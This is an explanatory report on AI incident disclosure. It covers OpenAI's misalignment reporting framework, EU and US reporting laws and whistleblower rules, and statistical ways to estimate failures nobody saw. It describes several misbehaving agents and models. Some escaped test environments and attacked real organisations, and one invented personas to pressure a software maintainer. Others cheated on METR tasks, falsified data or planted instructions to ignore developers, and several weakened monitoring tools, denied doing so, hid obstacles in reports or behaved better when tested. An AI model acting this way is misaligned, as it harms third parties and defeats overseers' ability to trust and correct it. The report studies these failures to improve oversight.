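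Infobae, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) gives 28. On either figure, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the cases, leaving more than 50 undisclosed. Most public evidence about AI failures doesn't show how many are missing, but here there are figures for both the cases the company knew about and those it had published.

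The number calls for some caution because it comes from one side in a lawsuit and no court has examined it. "Lost control" could cover anything from an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face. The state complains that OpenAI has provided little information about the cases, and Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the September demand with a 14-page letter about already public matters and did not hand over the documents he wanted.

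In a statement to NPR, OpenAI objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found, but it didn't address the number. Google, Anthropic and Meta have all reported break-ins by their models, and OpenAI's larger total may partly reflect a more thorough search or a broader definition. Ranking the companies by how many failures each has admitted to would therefore be a mistake.

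The 80 cases also don't show that the public now learns of a third of failures inside AI companies. They include only failures that OpenAI had found and was prepared to describe as a loss of control. The share that became public would probably have been smaller if a victim, outside researchers, journalists and politicians had not all been pressing for answers that year.

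## Incentives and laws that decide whether known failures are reported

OpenAI's staff already knew about the unpublished cases in California's lawsuit. Whether the public hears about such cases depends on what the company expects to gain or lose by publishing them, and on a few laws that require reports to a regulator.

### What a company weighs

A published account of a failure can become evidence in a lawsuit. Fifteen US states had demanded by early September 2026 that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* quotes the company's denial that its lawyers had discouraged staff from investigating the posts on the German wiki. The denial may well be true, but any company has some reason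 not to investigate, because a court can demand the documents an investigation produces.

Disclosure can also make an open company look worse than a secretive one. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, explain that OpenAI has faced particular scrutiny partly because its models have the most known troubling incidents. A competitor that never searched its logs for such incidents would escape that scrutiny.

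Disclosure mostly benefits others. OpenAI bore the embarrassment of admitting its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic and its victims learned of other break-ins because of that admission.

A company has more reason to report a failure if it expects somebody else to expose it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Failures that leave traces on other people's servers are therefore more likely to come out than equally serious failures that stay inside the company.

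### Good reasons to wait

Delaying a report can protect people. If an agent breaks into a server through an unknown flaw, publishing the details immediately would show other attackers how to do the same. Security researchers normally tell the software's developer first and publish after a fix. The risk of further attacks justifies withholding the technical details for a while, but it seldom justifies keeping the whole event secret after the fix.

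Early explanations are also often wrong. Outside investigators later corrected OpenAI's first account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic withdrew some of its early conclusions. But both companies were right from the start that their models had broken into real organisations. A company can publish what happened and label its explanation as provisional. If OpenAI had waited until it fully understood the attack, Anthropic would probably have searched its own logs later too.

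The affected organisations may also want time to change passwords and warn their customers, and publicity could attract other attackers. OpenAI let each organisation it notified decide whether to make its case public.

This approach can fail because the affected organisation often has the same reasons for silence as the AI company. If an agent copies patient records from a hospital, the hospital may fear lawsuits and bad press, so both parties who know about the failure would prefer to keep it quiet. The patients, and other hospitals that use the same model, have no say. The hospital has a fair claim to control the use of its name, but a much weaker claim to control evidence about how the model behaves.

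Leaving out the victim's name usually solves the problem. Anthropic published its July account before it had managed to reach one of the three organisations its models had attacked. Anonymity works less well when the details identify the victim, as they would if an agent entered a country's only national health insurance scheme. A short delay makes sense in such cases, but letting the victim block publication indefinitely would leave the public dependent on leaks.

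### The suspicion that disclosure is publicity

A story about an AI escaping its test environment also makes the AI look capable. It may be more flattering than the alternative explanation, that the company ran its tests on a badly secured network. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it blamed both weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress in its models.

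Publicity cannot explain everything OpenAI disclosed, however. The Hugging Face disclosure led to a lawsuit and hostile letters from Congress. Some of the cases are also embarrassing, such as one in which a model could not find earnings figures for a Californian county and made them up.

The suspicion is more plausible about which cases a company selects and how it describes them. Forlini quotes notes in which an unreleased model wrote to itself that it did not answer to corporations or governments, and a newspaper is far more likely to print that than a report about a misconfigured server. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. The reports are good evidence that certain failures have happened, but not of which kinds are most common.

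### From research findings to incident reports

Before September 2026, OpenAI mostly treated misalignment as a research question and described misbehaviour in papers or in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. ITPro reports that OpenAI said it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. Such delays do little harm if the purpose is to describe a model's general tendencies, since a paper about deception is still useful six months later, but they matter more to the owner of a website that the company's agents are currently using.

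Agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. After Reuters reported on the incident on 4 September, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing incidents as well as "misalignment properties". A model's tendency to exceed its instructions is one such property, but knowing about it would not have told the wiki's owner where the posts came from.

OpenAI claimed that no clear standard existed for reporting misalignment. The Next Web disputes this because OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But The Next Web concedes that the wiki posts fit neither category cleanly. OpenAI's claim is therefore fair for the wiki posts, though it would be a poor excuse for failing to report a break-in.

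### What the framework requires

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September with six initial reports. It is meant to cover misalignment in training, evaluations and deployment, and OpenAI says that it favours transparency even when the significance of a case is uncertain. Any employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams review it, and it then goes onto one of three tracks:

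- For a case that is "ready for disclosure", OpenAI promises a public report within six business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation should become public within 12 business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation can take longer. Fried and Sabin report that this track is generally for complex cases involving third parties.

OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay publishing the details for security or legal reasons, or to give others time to fix a flaw. A published report should explain what happened, what harm it caused and how OpenAI discovered it. Employees who want to publish a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

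This is an improvement on waiting until there are enough failures to fill a research paper. Two of the first six reports were about models that had uploaded files to public websites without permission. One of these failures happened in October 2025, about 11 months before the report, and the other in April 2026. If staff had flagged them at the time and put them on either of the faster tracks, the public would have known within weeks.

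The slowest track is the weak point because it has no fixed deadline. The failures that matter most to outsiders are the most likely to end up on it because they involve third parties, as the attack on Hugging Face, the wiki posts and the visits to government websites all did. The appeal also stays inside the company, and Forlini points out that OpenAI can still conceal cases because the framework is voluntary. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop "more objective" criteria with regulators and other companies, which suggests that the current criteria leave a lot to judgment.

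Two months after OpenAI adopted the framework, most of the cases California had counted were still unpublished. Some may have been on the slowest track, and others may have repeated a failure OpenAI had already described, but outsiders can't tell which. A regular count of the cases staff had flagged, published and set aside would help, even if the details of some had to stay secret.

### The reporting duties

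Several laws now require AI companies to report certain incidents to regulators, but none of them requires the companies to publish those reports.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No automatic publication |
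| EU Code of Practice | Providers of such models that have signed the code | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | The same authorities | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No automatic publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | National market surveillance authorities | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest or most widespread cases | No automatic publication |
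| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual reports by the office |

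The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models a year later. Companies can use the code to show that they comply.

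Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education. It has had little practical effect so far because the EU has postponed its main rules for these systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

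- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

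California's law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only harm caused in certain ways, such as when the model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closely modeled on California's but sets a much shorter reporting deadline.

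All these deadlines depend on what the company knows. Under Article 73, a provider has to report an incident once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. A company that never reads its logs may never trigger a deadline. The laws therefore mainly expose failures that a company has already noticed and attributed to its AI.

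Congress had not created an equivalent national duty by September. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. The Indian Express says OpenAI was working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule concerns a company's own information systems, so it fits poorly when the company's AI agent breaks into someone else's. A failure can also be serious for its victim without being material to investors in a trillion-dollar company.

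### Three failures under these rules

A chatbot might tell a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine. If the child suffered serious harm and the company learned that its model was involved, the EU code would probably require a report within 15 days, or within 10 if the child died. Article 73 probably wouldn't apply even once the postponed rules take effect, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. California and New York probably wouldn't require a report, because a wrong answer is not a loss of control in the ordinary sense and harm to one child is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

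If a pharmacist catches the mistake, no law in the table requires a report, even though the model gave the same answer. The company may not hear about the mistake anyway.

Suppose an internal agent tells an engineer that it ran every test on a new program when it skipped half of them. Nobody is hurt, so the EU's reporting duties don't apply. The AI Act also excludes most research and testing on models before their release. The agent deceived its developer, but only to make its work look finished, so California's deception category almost certainly doesn't cover it. A report would be much more likely if the agent had falsified its log to hide an attempt to copy its own weights.

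One of OpenAI's six reports falls between these extremes. Fried and Sabin describe an unreleased model from the Astra family that put instructions into summaries of its own work, including instructions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. This looks more like an attempt to get around the developer's controls, but the company would still have to decide whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even if OpenAI reported the case to California, the public might not know, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

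The wiki posts probably triggered no duty to report. No one has reported serious harm from them, and posting on a dormant site is hard to describe as a serious cybersecurity breach. The agents were arguably evading OpenAI's controls by communicating there, but that would be reportable under California's law only if they also deceived OpenAI and the catastrophic risk was materially higher.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the EU code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach much better, which would require a report within five days. In California, even that attack seems to fall outside the categories that require death, injury or a catastrophe, so any duty to report it would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

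OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. An internal team had just noticed agents using the first message board. Following those rules perfectly would probably not have made that discovery public.

### Employees who speak up

When a company decides not to report a failure, its employees may be the only people who can reveal it. Frenkel and colleagues report that two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, no extra security followed.

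OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith and allows anonymous reports. OpenAI also states that employees have the right to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, notes that the policy treats AI safety as a separate category of concern. The policy also requires OpenAI to acknowledge reports within two business days, provide updates within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after a case closes.

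These protections are useful, but they guarantee only a reply. The two employees who emailed the executives got one but failed to persuade them, and the public heard about the disagreement only because the two later spoke to the *New York Times* without permission.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids their employer to punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with suitable authority, but not reports to journalists.

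The EU's whistleblower rules, which cover breaches of the AI Act, can protect someone who goes public. Normally that person must first have reported to the authorities without getting appropriate action, unless, for example, the public is in imminent danger. They still need reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the law, which would be hard to show for a failure the company had no duty to report.

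Gizmodo notes that Reuters relied on two anonymous people for its report that OpenAI had known about the wiki posts for weeks. If they were employees in California, SB 53 probably didn't protect them for talking to Reuters. It would have protected them for reporting the posts to the attorney general only if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

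## Deception and cheating that pass for success

Reporting laws and whistleblower protections can only expose failures that somebody has noticed. Failures are harder to notice when the model's output makes them look like successes. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent can't find the fault, so it makes the program return exactly the answers needed to pass the tests and reports that it has fixed the bug. The engineer runs the tests, sees them all pass, and moves on.

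Concealed failures of this kind take three forms:

- The model completes a task by cheating. In its own tests, METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids.
- The model gives a false report about its own work, for example by claiming to have run checks that it skipped.
- The model behaves better when it believes that somebody is testing it, so the results make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

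The agent in the example both cheated and gave a false report. If it had told the engineer that it cheated, she could have rejected the work within a minute.

### False reports about finished work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether models report their work honestly. The first test used coding tasks likely to lead to dishonesty and counted false claims about what the model had done or checked. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that deleted users' files in July, made about four times as many false claims as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The second used a task that needed a web search when the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable about ten times as often as Astra.

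Both tests invite the failure, so their rates don't carry over to everyday work. OpenAI got closer to everyday work by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Each model continued from the same point with simulated tools, and an automated monitor looked for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's for minor problems, which include overstating how well the work had gone. It flagged serious problems far less often, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, so it could have missed misbehaviour they didn't write about.

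### When "deception" claims too much

Deceiving someone normally means creating a false belief on purpose. For a model, "on purpose" can mean that it gave the false answer because of the impression the answer would make, whether or not the model is conscious. A false report can also be a mistake, as when an agent claims to have run every test because it lost track during a long job.

Changing a model's incentives can help show whether it is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a quiz in which the o3 model learns that a high score will block its deployment. In a second version, a low score blocks deployment instead. A model that lacks the knowledge should do equally badly in both, so one that does badly only in the first version is probably underperforming on purpose. During one stage of o3's training, the model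 reasoned increasingly often about being in an evaluation, but only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly.

Written reasoning can be more direct evidence of deception. In another test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. In its reasoning, it wrote that "they can't check. So we can lie". But OpenAI also found cases where the written reasoning did not explain why the model had misbehaved.

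Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a fictional research task about the welfare of AI models. According to the system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm false data would do. Random errors should have appeared in both sets, though the extra instructions may have made the model more careful. Astra also repeated the false claims to a human in some follow-up questioning, which is harder to explain as carelessness.

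Deception is harder to identify from a model's actions alone. OpenAI points out that deliberately poor work in a test can look the same as a lack of ability. In October 2026, according to NDTV, OpenAI agents weakened tools for detecting misbehaviour during two internal coding jobs, and one agent then denied having done so. OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. The agent's denial can fairly be called false, but the evidence does not show that it was a lie.

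### The cheating that METR could not measure around

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

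METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but this time the estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated them:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
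| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The last estimate is nearly seven working weeks. Dropping the runs didn't solve the problem, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

The figure of 11.3 hours looks like the cautious choice, but it is cautious only about the cheating that METR detected. Any undetected cheating entered the result as success. Let $h$ be the share of runs that a model solves honestly, $c$ the share in which it gets the right result by cheating, and $d$ the share of that cheating that testers detect. If they count detected cheating as failure, the measured success rate is

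$s = h + c(1 - d)$

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, passes another 40 by cheating and fails the other 20. Testers who catch 90% of the cheating will record 44 successes and 36 cases of cheating. Now suppose a second model does the same but hides its cheating better, so the testers catch only 25% of it. They will record 70 successes and 10 cases of cheating, and the second model will look more capable and more honest than the first.

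When an AI tool makes an ordinary error, it doesn't try to hide it. An invented legal precedent may sound convincing, but the tool does nothing to stop a lawyer from checking it. When a model does conceal a failure, whether anyone notices depends partly on how well the model hides it, so the cases on record may be mostly those that were hidden badly.

Counting cheating as failure can also make a model look less capable than it is, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far more capable than other leading models.

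### Better behaviour under test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how it developed in o3. During a stage of training focused on ability, o3 began to write more often that it seemed to be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers want. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the frequency of these remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, although o3 had not trained on such tests during that stage. The released version still made such remarks occasionally, and the awareness affected how often it misbehaved.

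Developers and outside testers have since found higher rates in newer models. The GPT-6 Astra figures below come from its system card and are based on what the models wrote in their reasoning. The Claude figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic obtained them by inspecting the models' internal workings, and counted only transcripts in which awareness appeared to shape a choice.

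| Model | Setting | Share showing awareness | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | None given |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

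The rows use different tests, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also showed much more evaluation awareness, according to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, though the effect of this awareness was unclear.

A low rate of mentioning tests isn't necessarily reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had, but Transformer notes that Sol may have either noticed fewer tests or noticed them without mentioning it. Transformer also suggests that figures based on what GPT-6 Astra writes may be too low, because it puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did.

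A model's awareness of being tested affects the results only if it changes how the model behaves, and cheema complains that Anthropic did not report how much, or in which direction, it changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that did measure a change in a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. When the researcher took a task on which the model often cheated and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, and ordinary tests rarely include such a clear label.

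Test awareness can also make behaviour worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was for, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test and real cases were only approximately matched.

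The same uncertainty affects tests of more dangerous behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges, and in some runs it attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, so the institute can't yet tell whether it would attack real targets. Claude had attacked real companies while treating them as part of an exercise, so Astra's suspicion is little reassurance that it would leave real targets alone.

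Apollo had only three days to test Astra. Because of this and the high rates of awareness, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

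Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent persist through obstacles without exceeding its permitted scope. An agent that persists may also have more opportunities to cheat or falsely report success.

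The public learned of the tests on 28 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story. Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the report did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Readers therefore could not tell how often the model gave false accounts or how serious they were. If OpenAI had not already planned a launch, it could have retrained the model without anyone outside the company hearing of the results.

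OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to the system card, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI had not eliminated false or incomplete reports from the model it chose to release.

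### Is skilled deception rare, or does nobody catch it?

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring because OpenAI had detected it, reported it and avoided training the model in ways that might have taught it to hide its intentions. METR therefore thought OpenAI would probably also have noticed more dangerous tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. Another point in favour of this view is that skill comes in degrees, so if skilled deception were common, investigators should also be finding plenty of half-successful attempts.

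The opposing argument is that outsiders would see mostly clumsy cases whether skilled deception was rare or common. Suppose testers catch 90% of clumsy deceptions and 2% of skilled ones. If there are 100 clumsy cases and 10 skilled ones, they will find about 90 clumsy cases and probably no skilled ones. If there are 100 of each, they will find about 90 clumsy cases and two skilled ones. These results are too similar for anyone to infer confidently how common skilled deception is.

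METR accepts part of this argument. It would worry more about catastrophic misalignment if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Both sides can therefore accommodate a fall in detected cheating, but they disagree about what should come with it:

| If skilled deception is rare | If it is common but uncaught |
|---|---|
| Models behave about as well in ordinary use as in tests. | Models behave worse when they see no sign of a test. |
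| New ways of checking turn up few cases that older ones missed. | New ways of checking keep turning up cases that had passed as successes. |
| The cases that come to light stay mostly clumsy. | The cases that come to light become more skilful as models improve. |

Some models are now rarely caught cheating. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan caught GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of its tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But the rate depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's tests and about 30% of peralice's.

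A fall in a model's misbehaviour rate can be ambiguous even when OpenAI can read the model's written reasoning. In one test of whether o3 would falsify a log, the misbehaviour rate was 95.2% late in capability training and 0.7% in the released model. The rate of reasoning about monitoring or grading also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had just stopped writing down thoughts about being monitored or graded.

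Results from peralice's tests of Claude Fable 5.2 gave some support to the more worried side. The model cheated in only about 10% of the tests, far less than any other model. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automated graders had marked as cheating, Fable's explanations sounded so honest that the graders seemed wrong. A closer look showed that Fable had misstated numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution did. The graders were right, but a hurried human reviewer might have overruled them.

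## Estimating how many failures go unseen

People don't report failures that look like successes, so counting reports can't show how common these failures are. The most direct alternative is to examine every case in a chosen set, whether or not anybody complained.

### Reading every case

On 28 July 2026, a security alert at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff soon found an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The agent was meant to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ended the tests within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert readers.

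The alert led staff to one run, but the full review found 10 in which agents had gone beyond the test, taking a total of 19 actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

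The results differed greatly between models. Some of the figures below come from subtracting the published counts from the totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Share of runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8% |

The 8% figure is accurate for these 122 runs if the reviewers recognised every case, but it is weak evidence about the rate in any other setting. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its scope. Customers rarely create this combination of conditions. The faulty prompt can't fully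 explain the misbehaviour, though, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The overall figure also depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven equally often and each model's rate of misbehavior had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 3%.

The 10 runs were also not independent, which makes them weaker evidence about a rate than 10 unrelated runs would be. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. If GitHub had blocked that agent on the first day, several of the later cases might never have happened.

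### When a review finds nothing

The five other models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs, but their true rate need not be zero. If a model fails in a share $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is

$(1-p)^n$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

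$n \ln(1-p) = \ln(0.05) \approx -3$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A reviewer who finds no failures in 300 randomly chosen runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. On a service with a million runs a day, a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 daily failures.

The limit for 44 runs is about 7%, but those runs came from five models, an average of fewer than nine each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time, so AISI's test can't show that any one of the five is much safer than Mythos 5.

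Larger samples can support stronger conclusions. In Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, the model falsified no data in the 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm. The rule of three puts the rate in those runs below 0.015%. That is less than a tenth of the 0.17% rate in the runs without such instructions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Anthropic's log review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a reviewer would need to read about 70,500 randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

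All these limits assume that the reviewer would recognise a failure. If the reviewer recognises only a share $q$ of them, the limit rises to

$p \approx \frac{3}{nq}$

A review of 3,000 transcripts that finds no failures puts the failure rate below 0.1% if the reviewer never misses anything. If the reviewer catches only one failure in ten, the rate could be as high as 1%. Researchers can estimate the share of failures a reviewer catches by planting known errors, as the Princeton team did when it tested software on false legal citations. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, especially if a model has convincingly explained what it did.

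The sample must also come from the setting the reviewer wants to know about. A reviewer can't use three thousand coding sessions watched by an engineer to set an upper limit on failures in jobs that an agent runs alone overnight.

### Comparing two ways of finding failures

Capture-recapture, a technique ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can also estimate how many failures two detection channels have both missed. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch gives them an estimate of the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time, and from that they can estimate the total.

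Say an AI company's automated monitor finds 40 failures in a month, its employees report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The employees noticed 12 of the monitor's 40 cases, or 30%. If they were equally likely to notice any other failure, they must have noticed about 30% of all failures. They reported 30, so the total is about 100. In general, if one channel finds $a$ failures, the other finds $b$ and both find $m$, the estimate is

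$\hat{N} = \frac{a \times b}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$

The two lists contain $40 + 30 - 12 = 58$ different failures, so an estimated 42 went unseen.

The estimate is weak because it assumes that employees are no more likely to notice a failure the monitor found than any other. Some failures are easy for both to find. If an agent deletes a shared folder, the monitor will probably flag it and several engineers will notice, but both may miss an agent that quietly skips a test. The next table keeps the true total at 100 but divides it into easy and hard failures. The monitor finds 70% of the easy ones and the employees find 50%, while each finds 10% of the hard ones.

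| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Monitor finds | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Employees find | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Both find, on average | 17.5 | 0.5 | 18 |

The company still has lists of 40 and 30, but the overlap has grown from 12 to 18. The formula now gives about 67 failures instead of 100. The company has found 52 different failures, so it would estimate that about 15 are missing when the real number is 48.

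The size of the error depends on how closely the two channels' chances of success move together. Let $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$ be the average shares of failures that the two channels catch, and let $c$ be the covariance between their chances of catching each failure. The covariance is positive when both do better on the same cases. Apart from random variation,

$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + c/(\bar{p}_A \bar{p}_B)}$

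In the example, $c$ is 0.06 and the averages are 0.4 and 0.3, so the estimate is the true total divided by 1.5.

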